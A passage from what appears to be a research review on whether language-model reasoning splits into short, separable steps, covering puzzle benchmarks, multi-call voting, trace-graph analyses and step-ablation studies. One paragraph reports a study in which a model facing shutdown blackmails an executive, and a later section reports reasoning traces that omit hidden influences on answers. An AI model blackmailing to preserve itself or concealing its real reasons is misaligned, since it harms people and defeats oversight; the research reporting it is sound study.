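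Running out of tokens explains failures at 13 disks, and somewhat earlier if the reasoning uses much of the limit. It doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested models on the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens and found that they never reached it, so running out of tokens was not the main problem.

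The critics had a stronger case on River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs with a three-seat boat. Shojaee and colleagues used that boat size for all their larger groups, so their puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. However, Claude also failed the three-pair version, which has an 11-move solution.

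Khan and colleagues also objected that the models could not run code. When they let o4-mini use Python, it solved River Crossing with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, after simulating its first plan and finding that it didn't work. Without tools, the same model had sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. This is a strong objection to any general conclusion about whether the models can reason. But the test was meant to measure how well a model follows a long procedure in one context, and a program that makes the moves does that work for the model. Banning code therefore makes the puzzles more useful as evidence about that ability.

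### A million moves, one per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and had each call make one move.

Each call received the rules, the current position of every disk, the previous move and a fixed procedure. If disk 1, the smallest, had just been moved, the model had to make the only legal move of another disk. Otherwise, it had to move disk 1 to the next peg in a fixed order. The model returned its move and the new position of every disk, which became input for the next call.

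The system repeated each call until one answer had d more votes than any other. If a single answer is wrong with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^d).

The model made about one error in 1,000 moves. If errors are independent, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all million moves correctly, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, gives about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per move.

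Voting works well only when each call makes very few moves. If every call made 100 moves, two answers would match only if they agreed on all 100. The expected cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Some errors were not independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting because the model kept making the same mistakes, for no obvious reason. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, often because the model had become confused and was repeating itself.

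The number of disks had little effect on the error rate of a single move. Shojaee and colleagues had also given some of their models an algorithm, so knowing the method can't be the whole reason the separate calls succeeded. But the two experiments differed in more than context length, because the separate calls wrote down the new position after every move, while Shojaee and colleagues asked only for a list of moves. The comparison also wasn't at equal cost. The full list of moves would take about eight million tokens, far more than a single trace could have held under the earlier limit.

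Most importantly for the short-step assumption, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition themselves. They chose what counted as a step, what information a call needed and which procedure to follow, so that they could separate carrying out a plan from finding one. The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide, because the position of the disks is a Markov state. The result strongly supports the carried-state version of the assumption on tasks like this, but it does not test the discovery version.

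Meyerson and colleagues made a small start on the discovery version with multiplication. The same model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, voted on the proposals, and then repeated the process for each part. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% for six-digit numbers. This beat the model working alone, but its training data probably included many examples of how to split up a multiplication. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody could break into such small steps.

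### An attention tax and a handoff tax

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, explain the apparent contradiction between Tran and Kiela's result and the million-move result with a model of two losses. The attention tax is the reliability a worker loses because its context has grown. The handoff tax is what the next worker loses by starting from a note instead of the full history. Splitting a task helps when the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax it adds.

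Both taxes are in units of −ln(probability of success), which is nearly the same as the probability of failure when failures are rare, and which adds up from step to step. Suppose that every token in the context adds λ to this loss, each step adds k tokens, a note takes s tokens, and a handoff costs h. At step t, a single agent carries k(t − 1) − s more tokens than a fresh worker would. Adding up the extra loss over L steps and comparing it with L − 1 handoffs shows that one-step workers win when

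L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a note takes 300 tokens, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02. The right side is then 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and fresh workers do better on longer ones.

One step per worker isn't usually the best division, though. For long tasks, the best number of steps per worker is about

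√(2h / (λk)),

or four to five transactions here. A costly handoff favours longer stretches of work, and a steep attention tax favours shorter ones. If a model's reliability doesn't fall as its context grows, there is nothing to avoid and a single agent never loses.

The model fits the earlier studies fairly well. Questions that link a few facts need little context, so there is hardly any attention tax, and splitting them adds only the handoff tax. That matches the losses that Radhakrishnan et al. and Tran and Kiela measured. The model is also consistent with splitting doing better when Tran and Kiela corrupted most of the context. In the million-move puzzle, the note completely described the position, so a handoff lost almost nothing. The loss had to be that small because, with a handoff tax of 0.02, the chance of getting through even 100 one-step workers is below 14%, and the chance of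 getting through a million is effectively zero.

But Anchan and Sen already knew these results when they built the model, and they placed the results within it without measuring either tax. The model also fits the Tower of Hanoi less closely than it appears to. Some of the difficulty that the separate calls avoided may have come from reconstructing the disks' positions from a list of moves, rather than from length itself.

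Anchan and Sen's own experiment is a better test. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, ledgers with deposits, fees and withdrawals, some of which referred back to entries up to 12 steps earlier. One system kept everything in a single conversation, while the other started a new conversation every five transactions and passed a note from each to the next. They calculated from separate measurements of the two taxes that splitting should perform better from about ten transactions on.

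| Transactions | Final balance right, one context | Final balance right, fresh context every five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Splitting the work into separate calls did better than a single long conversation at all three lengths. On a slightly different measure of success, the predicted rates were within nine percentage points of the observed rates. In the single conversation, the error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when the context was short to 71% when it was longest.

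Each step had the same token limit in both systems, not counting the notes. For ledgers of 20 transactions, the split system wrote about twice as many tokens in total. For 100 transactions, the two systems wrote almost the same number, but the model read ten times as many tokens in the single conversation because it reread the growing history at every step.

The experiment didn't test ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover remains unconfirmed. The estimate of the handoff tax was also very uncertain, with an error range that included zero. The designers also knew what the notes had to contain, so they asked for the balance, every amount on hold and the last 12 transactions, which is exactly as far back as a later entry could refer. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem wouldn't know how far back the notes needed to go.

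Neither tax includes the work of finding a good division. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which the answers depended on investors' transactions scattered through long price tables. An expert divided the work so that separate agents handled each investor. With this division, GPT-5 scored 96.5 at a cost of $555, compared with 57.0 at $478 for a vote among whole attempts. The same division raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it couldn't do the individual steps. So separate contexts can score much higher at nearly equal cost if the model is capable enough and someone already understands how the task divides. Frameworks meant to organise the agents automatically improved scores on this task by at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost, and many ended up voting among whole attempts instead of dividing the work.

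## Which earlier steps a reasoning trace uses, read from its text

An expert who divides a task among separate agents has to know beforehand where to divide it. A model that reasons in one context doesn't need to know this, but its finished trace may show where the divisions were. A long trace could be read as a collection of small tasks that happen to share a context, in which case long-reasoning models also take short steps.

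Researchers have tested parts of this reading by turning traces into graphs. Each step is a point, and arrows run from each step to the later steps that use it.

### How to draw the graph

The methods differ in detail, but most follow the same outline.

1. Cut the trace into steps. A step may be a clause, a sentence or a paragraph. Some researchers have a program cut wherever the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and others have a language model choose the cuts.
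2. Label what each step does, such as planning, calculating, recalling a fact or checking.
3. Have a person or a language model mark which earlier steps each step uses. The usual rule asks for the smallest set that is enough. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), for instance, applies it to the final answer and asks for the fewest steps whose results are enough to derive it.
4. Measure the graph. Common measures are the number of links into each step and the share of dead ends, which are steps from which no path of arrows leads to the answer.

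For the carried-state version of the short-step assumption, the most useful quantity would be the width of the interface at each point. If we cut the trace after step k, the width is

w(k) = the number of steps up to k that some step after k uses.

Where w(k) is small, a short note could replace everything before the cut.

A small example that can be worked by hand is finding the diagonal of a rectangle with a perimeter of 34 cm and an area of 60 cm².

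| Step | Text | Earlier steps used | Uses the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Find the two sides, then use Pythagoras's theorem. | none | yes |
| 2 | The sides add up to half of 34, which is 17. | 1 | yes |
| 3 | Try 7 and 10. | 2 | no |
| 4 | Their product is 70, which is too large. | 3 | yes |
| 5 | Try 5 and 12. Their product is 60, so these are the sides. | 2 | yes |
| 6 | 5² + 12² = 169. | 1, 5 | no |
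| 7 | The square root of 169 is 13. | 6 | no |
| 8 | Check: 2 × (5 + 12) = 34. The diagonal is 13 cm. | 5, 7 | yes |

There are nine links between steps, and six of them connect adjacent steps. The longest link connects the plan in step 1 to step 6. Steps 3 and 4 do not lead to the answer. After step 5 the width is two, so a new worker could finish the problem given only the question and the note "the sides are 5 and 12; now use Pythagoras".

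Two of the labels in this trace are debatable, even though it looks easy to divide. Learning that 70 is too large suggests making the sides less equal, so step 4 may have led to step 5. With that link added, the trace has no dead ends. If we count the plan as used only in step 2, where the model starts to carry it out, the longest link shrinks from five steps to three.

Short links between steps, or narrow interfaces between blocks of steps, would support the view that a trace consists of separable parts. Late steps that return to many different early ones would count against it. A plan that governs every later step would be mixed evidence. It doesn't count against the carried-state version, because a plan fits easily in a note, but a step that makes sense only in light of the plan isn't self-contained in Ought's sense.

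### Few links into each step

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. It sorts steps into eight types and the links between them into 14, including links from a premise to a result, from a plan to the step that carries it out, and from a claim to a later step that contradicts it. Four of the researchers first labelled 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all, with two people working separately on each trace. Their agreement was 0.89 for step types and 0.92 for links, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

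Language models then labelled another 1,260 traces, which contained 247,700 steps in total. The traces came from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b) and two models without reasoning training. All five models responded to the same 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 hard science questions and 24 debating topics.

QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps per trace on a mathematics problem, while one of the ordinary models averaged 29 on a debating topic. But the average number of links into a step stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 for every combination of model and task. Steps in long traces therefore don't draw on noticeably more earlier steps than those in short ones, which is the best evidence in this corpus that traces have separable parts.

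A step with only two links can still depend on something hundreds of steps back, and Lee and colleagues don't report how long the links are. They do report that about 42.6% of the links would have to be removed to eliminate all crossings. Two links cross when one starts inside the span of the other and ends outside it. In the rectangle problem, for example, the link from step 5 to step 8 crosses the link from step 1 to step 6. Without crossings, a trace would divide into blocks nested like brackets, which would suit a model that hands each block to a copy of itself. Real traces are much less neatly nested. They may still have narrow interfaces, because the rectangle trace has a crossing but never needs a note with more than three items.

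Most of the checking is local. The models questioned or confirmed an intermediate step about 19 times per trace and checked a complete answer about six times. When they explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct statements rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after it. Local corrections usually come within a few steps of the error, so a model that kept only its recent work could make most of them.

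Assumptions affect more distant steps. A model that writes "suppose n is odd" may reason for a long time under that condition, and a worker given one of the later steps without the condition would think it false. Only 2.8% of steps were assumptions, but Lee and colleagues found over 2,500 places where a model worked through alternative assumptions one at a time.

Their method for finding errors is also a small test of factored evaluation. They asked a language model to judge whether each step was correct, giving it only the question and the earlier steps within two links of that step. Human reviewers checked 153 of the errors it reported and judged 61% to be clear errors and another 19% to be partly errors. That is a respectable result for a model that never saw the whole trace. But the reviewers looked only at reported errors, so we don't know how many the model missed. It was most likely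 to miss errors that show up only when a step is compared with a distant part of the trace.

### Going back to the beginning

A graph of single steps can hide the larger pattern of a trace. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, read DeepSeek-R1's traces and found the same four stages recurring. R1 first restates the problem. It then breaks the problem into parts and works to a first answer, a stage the paper calls the bloom. Next it reconsiders that work, often several times, in what the paper calls reconstruction cycles. Finally it commits to an answer. GPT-4o labelled 400 traces by stage, and the researchers inspected the labels. The time R1 spent on the first and last stages hardly varied between mathematics, reading, confusing sentences and harmful requests. Most of the variation was in the reconstruction cycles.

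One of their examples is a problem about counting the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 first treated the three as a block and got the correct answer, 720. It then fixed Pierre's seat and got 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle. It flagged the conflict and continued. In the 13th cycle it got 240 again using much the same method, in the 18th it abandoned a new idea almost immediately, and in the 20th it got 480.

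Late steps return to early ones here, as critics of short steps would expect, but they need little from them. To compare 720 with 240, a cycle needs the question, the two answers and perhaps a line on how R1 got each. Marjanović and colleagues liken the cycles to sampling several answers one after another, which a developer could do in separate calls. R1 also made poor use of having the whole trace in view. It often rechecked an assumption it had already checked several times, a habit the researchers call rumination.

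The early plan seems to matter more than the early calculations. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from a trace's graph, without its text, whether the answer was right. When the network correctly predicted success, it relied mostly on steps in the first 20 to 25% of the trace, where the reasoning model was setting up the problem and splitting it into parts. When it correctly predicted failure, it relied mostly on steps in the middle that combined many earlier lines of reasoning.

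If good traces split the problem early, the model can often pose the subquestions before it has done most of the work, which supports the discovery version of the short-step assumption. Steps with many incoming links are the hardest to hand to someone else, and they were more common in the failures. The merging may not have caused those failures, since a model may merge many lines of reasoning because it has already gone wrong. The traces also came from only three fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

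### Abandoned branches and dead ends

A lot of a long trace leads nowhere. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured this with the failed-step fraction:

FSF = number of steps in abandoned attempts / number of all steps.

"Failed" here means that the model gave up on the attempt, so a trace can be wrong from start to finish and still have a fraction of zero. In the rectangle problem, the fraction is 2/8, or 25%.

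Feng and colleagues had ten reasoning models answer 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions 16 times each. They compared traces only with others by the same model for the same question, because hard questions produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Shorter traces again tended to be right more often, as did traces with less reviewing of earlier work, though Claude 3.7 did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. Of the three measures, only the failed-step fraction predicted correctness for all ten models on both sets of questions. When they drew 64 attempts at each 2025 AIME problem and kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13% higher than with a random pick.

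An abandoned branch seems well suited to a separate worker that could explore it and report in one line that it doesn't work. Keeping the branch in the context may even hurt performance, since the models did better when they continued from traces with a failed branch removed.

Another way of describing a trace's shape predicts whether its answer is right better than length does. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned traces into trees. They had a language model outline the solution, match each stretch of the trace to points in the outline, and label the stretch as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. Whenever the trace returned to an earlier point in the outline, they added a new branch to the tree there. On sets of DeepSeek-R1 answers that were half right and half wrong, a classifier that used only length predicted correctness with 72.4%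 accuracy, and one that used the tree reached 77.1%.

A tree can't show a step that combines two results, because each node has only one parent. This makes it a poor tool for measuring interfaces, and it also reduces accuracy somewhat. Banfi and colleagues compared all three methods on science questions.

| Model that wrote the traces | Length | Tree | Graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
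| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

So the shape of a trace carries some information about whether it worked, but not a great deal.

In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three language models draw the links between steps in the same traces, which came from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model after ordinary reinforcement learning. Depending on which model drew the links, 19.5%, 20.1% or 25.3% of the steps had no path to the answer. These traces averaged only about nine steps, so the figures can't represent traces of several hundred steps.

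For long traces, the closest figure covers only erroneous steps. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the reasoning models' erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, 14.4% fed into a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a right one. The share of unused errors ranged from 64% for gpt-oss-120b to 89% for DeepSeek-R1, both on the mathematics problems. When they examined 30 of the unused errors by hand, most were on routes the model had abandoned or in steps it had soon corrected. Correct steps may well reach the answer much more often. Banfi and colleagues' figure of 49.0% measures how much shorter a trace could be without its unneeded or badly ordered steps, so it isn't an estimate of how many of all steps go unused.

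Training can remove most dead ends. Zhou and colleagues give the final answer a credit of 1 and pass it backwards, with each step dividing its credit among the steps it used, so that a successful trace's false starts aren't rewarded along with everything else. In the rectangle problem, if all links count equally, half of step 8's credit goes to step 5 and half to step 7. Step 7 passes its half to step 6, which splits it equally between steps 1 and 5. Step 5 then has three quarters, which it passes to step 2. Steps 3 and 4 get nothing, and the plan in step 1 gets the full credit of 1 because every path leads back to it.

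They combined this credit with a measure of whether each step made the right answer more likely, and trained the model on the result. Dead ends fell to 5.4–5.7% of steps, the average trace shrank from about nine steps to about four, and accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points on four sets of mathematics problems. At least for this small model, most of the dead ends weren't necessary.

### How far to trust the links

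The hand-labelled traces show that people can agree closely on which steps a trace uses, but language models drew nearly all the links behind these results. On those traces, the best model that Lee and colleagues tried scored 0.65 for links, where 1 would mean that it found every link people had drawn and added no others. When a person corrected the machine's labels for 30 traces instead of labelling them from scratch, the score was 0.87, but it is easier to accept a plausible link than to draw the same one independently.

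The broad findings seem to change less than the finer ones when a different model does the labelling. With Google's Gemini models as labellers, 89.3% of DeepSeek-R1's errors on the mathematics problems never reached the answer, compared with 89.7% with GPT-5.1. The share of errors that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%.

The labelling model's instructions also affect how far back the links reach. *ReasoningFlow* uses a prompt that describes the relevant steps as usually close by. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses one with instructions not to forget long-range dependencies and to make sure that a path leads to the final answer. Graphs made with these two prompts could differ in link length and dead ends even if the traces were the same.

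This matters most for plans. Lee and colleagues note in their labelling guide that a broad plan can affect tens or hundreds of later steps, but they link a plan mainly to the steps that begin to carry it out. A plan that governs half the trace may then appear as one or two short arrows. Zhou and colleagues gave a separate label to links from steps that are helpful but not strictly required. Measured against the majority label from three other models, their chosen labeller scored 83 out of 100 on strictly required links but only 35 on the merely helpful ones. The graphs are therefore most reliable about which results feed into which calculations, and least reliable about how a plan or a failed attempt influenced what the model tried next, which is central to much of the dispute over short steps.

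Even perfect labels would describe only the text, so *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats such a graph as part of the model's output and not as a picture of its hidden reasoning. In the rectangle problem, a model that has often met the well-known right triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 may have had the diagonal as soon as it wrote "5 and 12", even though the text gets it by adding 25 and 144. Real traces show some sign of this gap between the text and the hidden reasoning. When Lee and colleagues compared their links with the effects of blocking a model's attention to earlier steps, those effects predicted the links hardly better than choosing the nearest steps did.

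## What happens when steps in a trace are changed or removed

The text of a trace can't show which steps the model used, so researchers have also changed traces to measure the effect, and recorded what a model attends to as it writes. *Thought Anchors* uses both methods in three tests that score individual sentences. The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

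### Three tests of a sentence's influence

The simplest test makes the model write the rest of the trace again. To score a sentence S, the researchers cut the trace just before S and had the model continue 100 times, then did the same from just after S. The model sometimes began by rewriting S in other words, so they counted only the continuations that replaced S with a sentence of different meaning. The score compares the two sets of final answers:

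importance(S) = D(answers without S ‖ answers with S).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero if the probability distributions P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more.

Plans and expressions of doubt scored higher than calculations. An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. The results differ because a calculation can supply the answer even if the model was bound to do that calculation once it had chosen a plan.

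Another test switched off attention heads, the components that look up earlier text. Some of this model's 1,920 heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and they tend to concentrate on the same ones. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and very little to calculations. Switching off the 512 most concentrated heads lowered accuracy on a set of 32 problems from 64.1% to 27.7%. Switching off 512 less concentrated heads in the same layers lowered it to 37.3%, so the concentrated heads matter more than others, but not by a wide margin.

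The last test blocks all attention to one sentence, i, and measures how much this changes the model's predictions for a later sentence, j:

effect(i → j) = average over the tokens t in sentence j of log D(p′_t ‖ p_t).

Here p_t is the model's probabilities for token t in an ordinary run, and p′_t is the same probabilities when no later token can attend to sentence i. The wording of the trace stays fixed. Resampling captures all of a sentence's later effects, whereas masking is meant to isolate direct links between pairs of sentences. The two methods agreed only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

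### How many bits are in 66666?

The main example in *Thought Anchors* is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits at four bits each would give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The right-hand column lists what a separate worker would need for each stretch of the trace, judging from its text.

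| Sentences | What the model writes | What a separate worker would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–11 | Five digits of four bits each make 20 bits | The question |
| 12–13 | A leading zero might change this, so try converting to decimal | The question and the first method |
| 14–33 | 6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430 | "What is base-16 66666 in decimal?" |
| 34–41 | 419,430 lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so it has 19 bits | "How many bits does 419,430 have?" |
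| 42–45 | 19 conflicts with the earlier 20 | The two answers |
| 46–63 | Both calculations again, with the same results | The same two questions |
| 64–66 | The difference may come from leading zeros | The two answers and the first method |

Resampling gave the highest score in the trace to sentence 13, the decision to convert to decimal. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer misses this, because the model hasn't yet done any of the conversion.

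Masking revealed links between sentences much farther apart. The doubt in sentence 12 affected the conflicting result in sentence 43 and the explanation in sentence 66. The decimal value in sentence 32 affected the decision in sentence 46 to recheck it and the confirmation in sentence 59.

The link across 54 sentences carries so little information that it doesn't require one long context. A note such as "five digits of four bits gives 20, but check leading zeros; converting to decimal gives 419,430 and 19 bits" would be enough to finish the problem. The two calculations in the middle are also self-contained in Ought's sense, since a worker could do either without knowing about the other.

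Choosing the calculation was harder. In one of the alternatives it wrote to sentence 13, the model noted that the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary. That is the shortest route to the answer, since the only step left is to drop the leading zero, yet the model still got the problem wrong. So this trace fits the existence version of the short-step assumption well, but supports the discovery version less.

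A trace can have a few influential sentences without being modular. A plan could divide the work into parts that proceed separately, or every later step could keep using the plan, so that the parts share a common context. Resampling can't distinguish these cases, because sentence 13 would score just as highly if the model never used it again after starting the conversion. The attention results suggest that models keep returning to plans, although attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the model uses it. Either way, a plan this short is evidence against self-contained steps but not against the carried-state version.

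### Masked attention against labelled links

Lee and colleagues found that masking was little better than picking the nearest steps at identifying the links a careful reader would draw. If masking measured logical dependence, it should find many of those links. The result held whether or not the model had reasoning training, and on both mathematics and science questions. Masking scores beat chance, but apparently only because high scores and the reader's links are both concentrated among nearby steps.

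They then examined 30 pairs of steps with extremely high masking scores but no labelled link. In 23% of these pairs, the labelling model had missed a real link. In the rest, the steps had no connection in the text or only an indirect one.

This weakens both methods as evidence about how a model divides its work. Masking creates conditions absent from the model's training, so some of the measured change may come from that disruption rather than the loss of a needed premise. The labelled graphs still describe the text, but the finding that steps in long traces have only one or two incoming links doesn't show how much of its context the model used to write each step.

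### Steps that barely affect the answer

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported that between 30% and 60% of the steps in reasoning models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on their answers. The figure comes from work by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*

They treated each sentence as a step and altered it by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers. If a step had no numbers, they deleted it. They then stopped the trace right after that step, added the words "The final result is", and measured the model's confidence in a, the answer it gives after the complete trace. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. The score is

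½ × ( |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)| ),

where s is the step, C is everything before it, and a prime marks the altered version. The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when everything before it is sound. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier work is unreliable.

Zhao and colleagues called a step decorative if its score was 0.005 or lower. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, and some were checks. In one trace, the model calculated a length of 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait" and recalculated it more precisely. Every sentence of the second calculation scored below 0.005.

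These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace has no effect on the answer. The method forces an immediate answer, so it can miss steps whose effect comes later, just as the older test missed sentence 13. A good plan, for example, may not raise the model's confidence until the model has carried it out. On an easy problem, the model may also be sure of the answer before it writes anything, and then no step can change its confidence much.

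Removing many steps at once gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from what was left. The model kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps first. They also trained a smaller model on 300 shortened traces. Its average trace on the same kind of problem fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

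Apparently, half of a trace can be removed without much loss, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to pass short notes between steps. But the deletion happened after the model had written the whole trace. The model may have reached the remaining steps only because it first wrote some of the deleted ones, as when a failed attempt suggests a better plan. A shortened trace is therefore evidence that a shorter path to the answer exists, but not that the model could have found it without the deleted steps. The trained model is some evidence that it could, at least on problems where its traces were short to begin with.

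### Why removing one step can mislead

Deleting steps one at a time makes a trace look less connected than it is if the model has written the same thing twice. In the base-16 problem, the model states the decimal value in sentences 32 and 33 and again in sentences 58 and 60. After sentence 60, we could delete any one of the four and the number would still be in the trace. Each sentence would appear unnecessary, although the model might need at least one of them to reach the answer. Masking has the same weakness because it leaves the wording of the other sentences unchanged.

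If two steps in a trace contain the same essential fact, deleting one at a time gives each a score of 0. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each half the credit because it averages a step's contribution over every possible order of adding the steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that Leo Gao applied it to chains of thought in 2023. Calculating it exactly for 144 sentences would require considering 2^144 combinations, so researchers can only estimate it from samples.

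A model can also restate an idea after researchers remove the sentence that expressed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how persistently this happens. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, removed any new sentence with a similar meaning, and repeated this until the idea no longer reappeared. They then compared final outcomes using only the traces from which the idea was entirely absent.

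The main test was a fictional scenario in which a model acting as a company's assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In traces that ended in blackmail, the ordinary resampling score was about the same for every kind of sentence. With the stricter score, sentences that planned the blackmail clearly mattered more than the others. Removing a sentence only once had hidden this difference, because the model could write the plan again a few lines later. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals and had almost no effect on the outcome.

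Changing a step instead of removing it causes a different problem, because the model may detect the change. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in a fixed format. To add 435 to 111, for example, it writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed one digit, such as 511 to 611 at the start of the second sum, and checked whether the model wrote 641. Averaged across steps, the model used the altered number only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

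When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 traces they read. They also altered the number inside the network, after some early layers had already processed the original text. For the one step they studied most closely, changes in the middle layers made the model follow the altered number much more often. They suspect that the early layers detect the inconsistency and that the model then stops relying on the faulty step. If so, the model may well use the step when it is unaltered, rather than calculating the sum without it.

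Zhao and colleagues also made small changes to numbers, so some of the steps they classed as decorative may be ones that the model normally uses but disregards when they are altered. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. In the blackmail scenario, sentences that researchers wrote or copied from other traces changed the outcome very little, while sentences that the model might have written at that point sometimes prevented the blackmail altogether.

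### Influences that the text leaves out

Sometimes a trace omits the reason for its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made a wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a trace that reached that wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening of the trace under the same question without the hint, and let the model finish it 100 times.

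The more of the trace Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues describe this as real but biased reasoning, not a justification made up afterwards.

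Many weak influences can add up to a different answer even though none of them scores highly, which complicates the idea of a few anchor sentences. A supervisor who checks one step at a time could also miss the bias, because each step may look reasonable. The biased steps still affected the answer after the hint was removed, so a note that repeated their conclusions could pass the bias on to a worker who had never seen the hint.

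Such omissions seem to be uncommon in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading reasoning on naturally worded questions without planted hints, but describes it as rare and most chains as faithful and informative. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison found reasoning models considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, though only on one type of hint.

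Specially trained models have produced more extreme results. Quanta Magazine describes one experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought, and another in which incorrect or irrelevant traces did not hurt performance on a formal reasoning task. The researchers it interviewed acknowledged that such findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems. The findings still show that extra tokens can help a model even when they are meaningless as text.

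Critics of short-step decomposition have even less reason to judge by a trace's length, because much of the text may be repetitive or unused. Its defenders also can't treat a line such as "now convert to decimal" as a boundary in the model's computation, because the model may have already begun the next part or may never have separated the parts.

Because the text of a trace can differ from the model's computation, it is also uncertain how much of the trace a written note can replace. When a transformer attends to an earlier token, it uses the internal results its layers computed there, which can include more than the word itself. A model that starts from the note in a fresh context has only the note's words. The note for the base-16 problem looks complete to a human reader, but the only way to find out whether it is enough for the model is to delete the rest of the history and let the model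 continue.

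## Reasoning that keeps only its most recent tokens

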